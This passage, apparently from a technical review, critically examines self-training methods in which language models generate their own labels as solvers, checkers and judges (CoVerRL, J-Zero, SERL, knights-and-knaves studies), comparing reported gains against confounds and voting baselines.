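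These figures can mislead because they depend on how many solutions are right. After training, Qwen3-1.7B solved only 9.8% of the AIME problems at the first attempt. A checker that rejected everything would have been right about 90% of the time, so this checker's 48.9% accuracy means it still approved roughly half of the wrong solutions. The mathematics part of RewardBench is a cleaner test, since the solutions and labels come from elsewhere. There the three checkers improved from 46.8% to 56.4%, from 58.6% to 70.0% and from 49.7% to 60.9%. Pan and colleagues don't give checker accuracy after majority-only training.

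The solver's reported accuracy is an average over four benchmarks, given first for the initial attempt and then after the model has checked its solution and revised it if it found a fault.

| Model | Untrained | Majority-only training | CoVerRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4 → 27.1 | 33.1 → 33.0 | 36.9 → 38.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.8 → 22.0 | 30.0 → 29.4 | 33.2 → 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 → 28.5 | 41.1 → 41.1 | 43.8 → 45.8 |

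CoVerRL's advertised gains of 4.7 to 5.9 points come from comparing scores after revision, which took extra computation on every problem. On first attempts, CoVerRL was ahead by 2.7 to 3.8 points.

Training the checker does seem to matter. When Pan and colleagues left the checker role out of training for Qwen3-1.7B, first-attempt accuracy averaged 33.4%, hardly better than majority-only training. But a much simpler rule also did well. Dropping problems whose majority answer had less than 20% of the votes, with no checker at all, gave 35.2%, more than half of CoVerRL's first-attempt gain. (A cut-off of 10% gave no gain.)

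The comparison is also confounded because CoVerRL used a looser limit than majority-only training on how far one update may move the model. When CoVerRL used the same limit, its lead shrank from 3.8 points to 1.3 on first attempts, and from 5.7 to 1.7 after revision. Majority-only training collapsed under the looser limit, so tolerating that limit may be a real benefit of the checker, but it isn't the benefit the paper argues for.

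Training a checker on majority labels can also fail. When Pan and colleagues combined these labels with an existing recipe for training a model to check and revise its work, the checker learned to reject everything, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero. They attribute this to imbalanced data, since solutions that reach the majority answer look alike while wrong ones vary a lot. CoVerRL therefore uses equal numbers of checks on solutions that reach the majority answer and solutions that don't. Under GRPO, each group's influence on training is then proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's current chance of giving the rewarded verdict. If the checker approves 95% of the majority's solutions but rejects only half of the others, the weights are 0.22 and 0.50, so training concentrates on learning to reject.

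### J-Zero: pairs with a known order

Open-ended tasks such as writing an email have no final answer to count. J-Zero handles them with three models and trains each in turn:

- The challenger writes tasks. It earns more when the judge gives the solver's responses low scores, and loses reward for repetitive or malformed tasks.
- The solver responds to the tasks on which its scores vary most, and its reward is the judge's score.
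- The judge learns from pairs of responses to further tasks, one of which counts as better.

If the judge's own scores decided which response was better, training would strengthen any biases the judge had. Chu and colleagues instead rank the responses in each pair by how they were produced. In one kind of pair, the solver and the challenger both answer the task, and the solver's response counts as better because only the solver trains on answering. In the other kind, the challenger splits the task into three to five subtasks, the solver handles each one, and the challenger combines the results. The combined response counts as better than the solver's own response to the whole task.

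These labels don't depend on the judge, but they can still be wrong. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the responses in both orders and left out ties. Claude preferred the solver's response to the challenger's 87.9% of the time in the first round and about 66% later, as the tasks got harder. It preferred the combined response only 21.1% of the time in the first round and less than half the time until the fourth, after which the figure rose to between 70% and 80%. The judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds of label, so by this measure about 55% of its first-round labels were right, little better than chance.

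### How much came from training the judge?

Solvers with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored on average 4.2 points higher with J-Zero than with R-Zero on tasks with checkable answers, and 8.0 points higher on open-ended ones. But J-Zero had a head start, because its judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on preference data, and R-Zero has no such judge. The "zero data" in the paper's title therefore describes only the training loop, not the judge's earlier training.

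A version with a frozen judge separates the two effects. The table gives average scores for the 4-billion-parameter solver.

| Method | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained solver | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero, frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero, without subtask pairs | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| J-Zero, without solver–challenger pairs | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

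Training the judge accounts for 1.7 of the 4.7 points gained over R-Zero on checkable tasks and 4.4 of the 8.2 gained on open-ended ones. The rest of the gain also appeared with a frozen judge. With a smaller starting judge of 3 billion parameters, co-training added 0.6 points on checkable tasks and 2.8 on open-ended ones.

Joint training has a more striking effect on how long improvement lasts. J-Zero's scores rose through all ten rounds, while those of R-Zero and a related method called G-Zero declined after two. The frozen-judge version kept pace for about three rounds and then levelled off. Chu and colleagues think the solver had by then reached the limit of what a fixed judge can tell apart. This fits the timing, but they don't test it directly.

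The gains were much smaller when Llama 3.2 3B was the solver and challenger. J-Zero then led R-Zero by 1.1 points on checkable tasks and 0.3 on open-ended ones. Other language models assigned the open-ended scores, and most of the gain over R-Zero on those tasks came from a single benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.

The judge itself improved only a little, from 92.6% to 94.0% accuracy on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models. Nearly all of the improvement was on hard pairs, where the better response has the plainer style. Accuracy on those rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, while on easy pairs, where the better response also has the more polished style, it fell slightly, from 97.4% to 96.7%. So style seems to affect the judge's scores less than it did before training. Resampling couldn't have achieved this, because the judge is a scalar reward model, which gives the same response the same score each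 time.

### SERL: rewarding agreement with oneself

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one model, Qwen3-8B, as both writer and judge, with no separate reward model. For each prompt, the model writes four responses and judges each of the six possible pairs four times, twice in each order, for 24 verdicts. A response's reward is its share of wins, and these shares also rank the four responses. A verdict's reward is +1 if it agrees with that ranking, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 if the two responses are tied.

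This differs slightly from rewarding the majority verdict. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have 9, 7, 5 and 3 wins, but B beat A in three of their four comparisons. A still ranks higher because it won every comparison with C and D. The three verdicts for B therefore earn −1, and the one for A earns +1. Because verdicts on other pairs can outweigh the majority on a given pair, the judge has to be consistent across the whole group.

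A judge could still be consistently wrong. If it always preferred flowery prose, its verdicts would agree perfectly and earn the full reward. Ou and colleagues guard against two known biases. They swap the order of the responses, so a judge that always picks the first one contradicts itself. Without the swapping, the judge developed a preference for the second response. To limit length bias, they count a comparison only if the responses differ in length by less than about 20%, and they give shorter winners more credit. Summaries stayed at about 600 tokens with this rule but grew past 1,000 within a few steps without it. The method has no comparable protection against biases that its designers didn't anticipate.

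The extended version of *SERL* (2025) reports that the judge's average reward rose from 0.45 to 0.6, which it describes as 80% accuracy in "global consistency", meaning agreement with the judge's own ranking. The 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because every verdict helps to determine the ranking it is scored against. Ignoring the length rule, a judge that tossed a coin for all 24 verdicts would earn about 0.29 on average, or 64% agreement. Ou and colleagues don't test the judge against gold labels, so its accuracy may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

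Indirect evidence suggests that rewarding the judge helped somewhat. On AlpacaEval 2, the writer's length-adjusted win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9% with the full method, and to 54.5% when only the writer earned rewards. GPT-4-class judges decide these win rates, so the result could reflect better verdicts or a drift towards a style that such judges like.

### Where self-made labels fall short

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, asked how close a model that supplies all its own labels can get to the performance of one trained with gold labels. They mostly used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, if A says B is a knave and B says both are knights, then A is the knight. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

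The model writes eight solutions per puzzle and checks each one 16 times. With the usual threshold of 60%, a solution counts as correct if at least ten checks approve it and as wrong if at least ten reject it. The method discards the rest. Training then makes the solutions labelled correct more likely relative to those labelled wrong. The table shows Gemma 3 4B's accuracy in per cent by the number of people in the puzzle.

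| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| Own labels, one round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Own labels, two rounds | 74.2 | 46.9 | 20.3 | 43.3 |
| Own labels, three rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Own labels, easy then harder puzzles | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| Gold labels, one round | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
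| Gold labels, easy then harder puzzles | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

Training on puzzles with two or three people also improved results on puzzles with more people, so the model learned more than how to solve the training puzzles. But the third round of training did not improve results on the hardest puzzles, and even the best version trained on its own labels got four out of five of them wrong. One round of training on gold labels worked better than three rounds on the model's own labels.

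The gap to results with gold labels depends on the model. Gemma 3 1B gained almost nothing, while Gemma 3 12B reached 52.8% when the checker also wrote feedback and the solver revised its solutions, close to the 53.6% with gold labels. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 17.3% to 19.4%, far below the 30.6% it reached with gold labels. Gains on ordinary mathematics were small, such as from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 for Gemma 3 4B. Doubling the training pairs from 20,000 to 40,000 lowered accuracy on two of the benchmarks.

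Qi and colleagues also counted how often at least one of 32 solutions was right. For Gemma 3 4B on the puzzles, this was 78.0% before training and 78.8% after three rounds, while the accuracy of a single solution rose from 31.0% to 44.1%. The training mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find by sampling. Voting also chooses among sampled solutions, so a plain vote over the untrained model's answers might have recovered part of the gain, but they don't report one.

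### Is there a fair comparison with plain voting?

As with judges trained on fixed labels, a fair test would score the untrained and co-trained versions of the same model, each with and without voting. Both versions should judge the same new items with gold labels, using equal computation per item. If the co-trained judge writes four times as much per verdict, the untrained judge should get four votes for each vote the co-trained judge gets.

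None of these papers runs that test on a judge. Zuo and colleagues compare a trained solver with its starting model's majority vote, but they test answers rather than judgements, and they use the same questions for training and testing. Pan and colleagues let CoVerRL check and revise its answers. The same compute could produce two or three votes from a model trained with majority voting alone, but they don't report any results for voting at test time.

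The closest evidence comes from two small experiments by Qi and colleagues. In one, Gemma 3 4B repeatedly checked 100 solutions to knights-and-knaves puzzles, half of them correct, and a solution passed if at least 60% of the checks approved it. One round of training raised the accuracy of this vote from 55% to 72%. The number of incorrect solutions that passed fell from 21 to 9 out of 50, and the number of correct ones that passed rose from 26 to 31 out of 50. The training used the model's checks only to choose which solutions to learn from, so its checking improved as a side effect of learning to solve the puzzles.

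In the other experiment, the untrained model checked solutions to 60 puzzles, once or three times each, with four different prompts. Taking the majority of three checks instead of using one changed its accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.7 points, and by 0.2 on average. The two results favour training by a wide margin, but the puzzles in the training experiment came from the training set, and three votes are far fewer than the 16 checks that Qi and colleagues normally used. They also didn't compare training the checker on the model's own labels with training it on gold labels, so their results don't show that co-training in particular caused the improvement.
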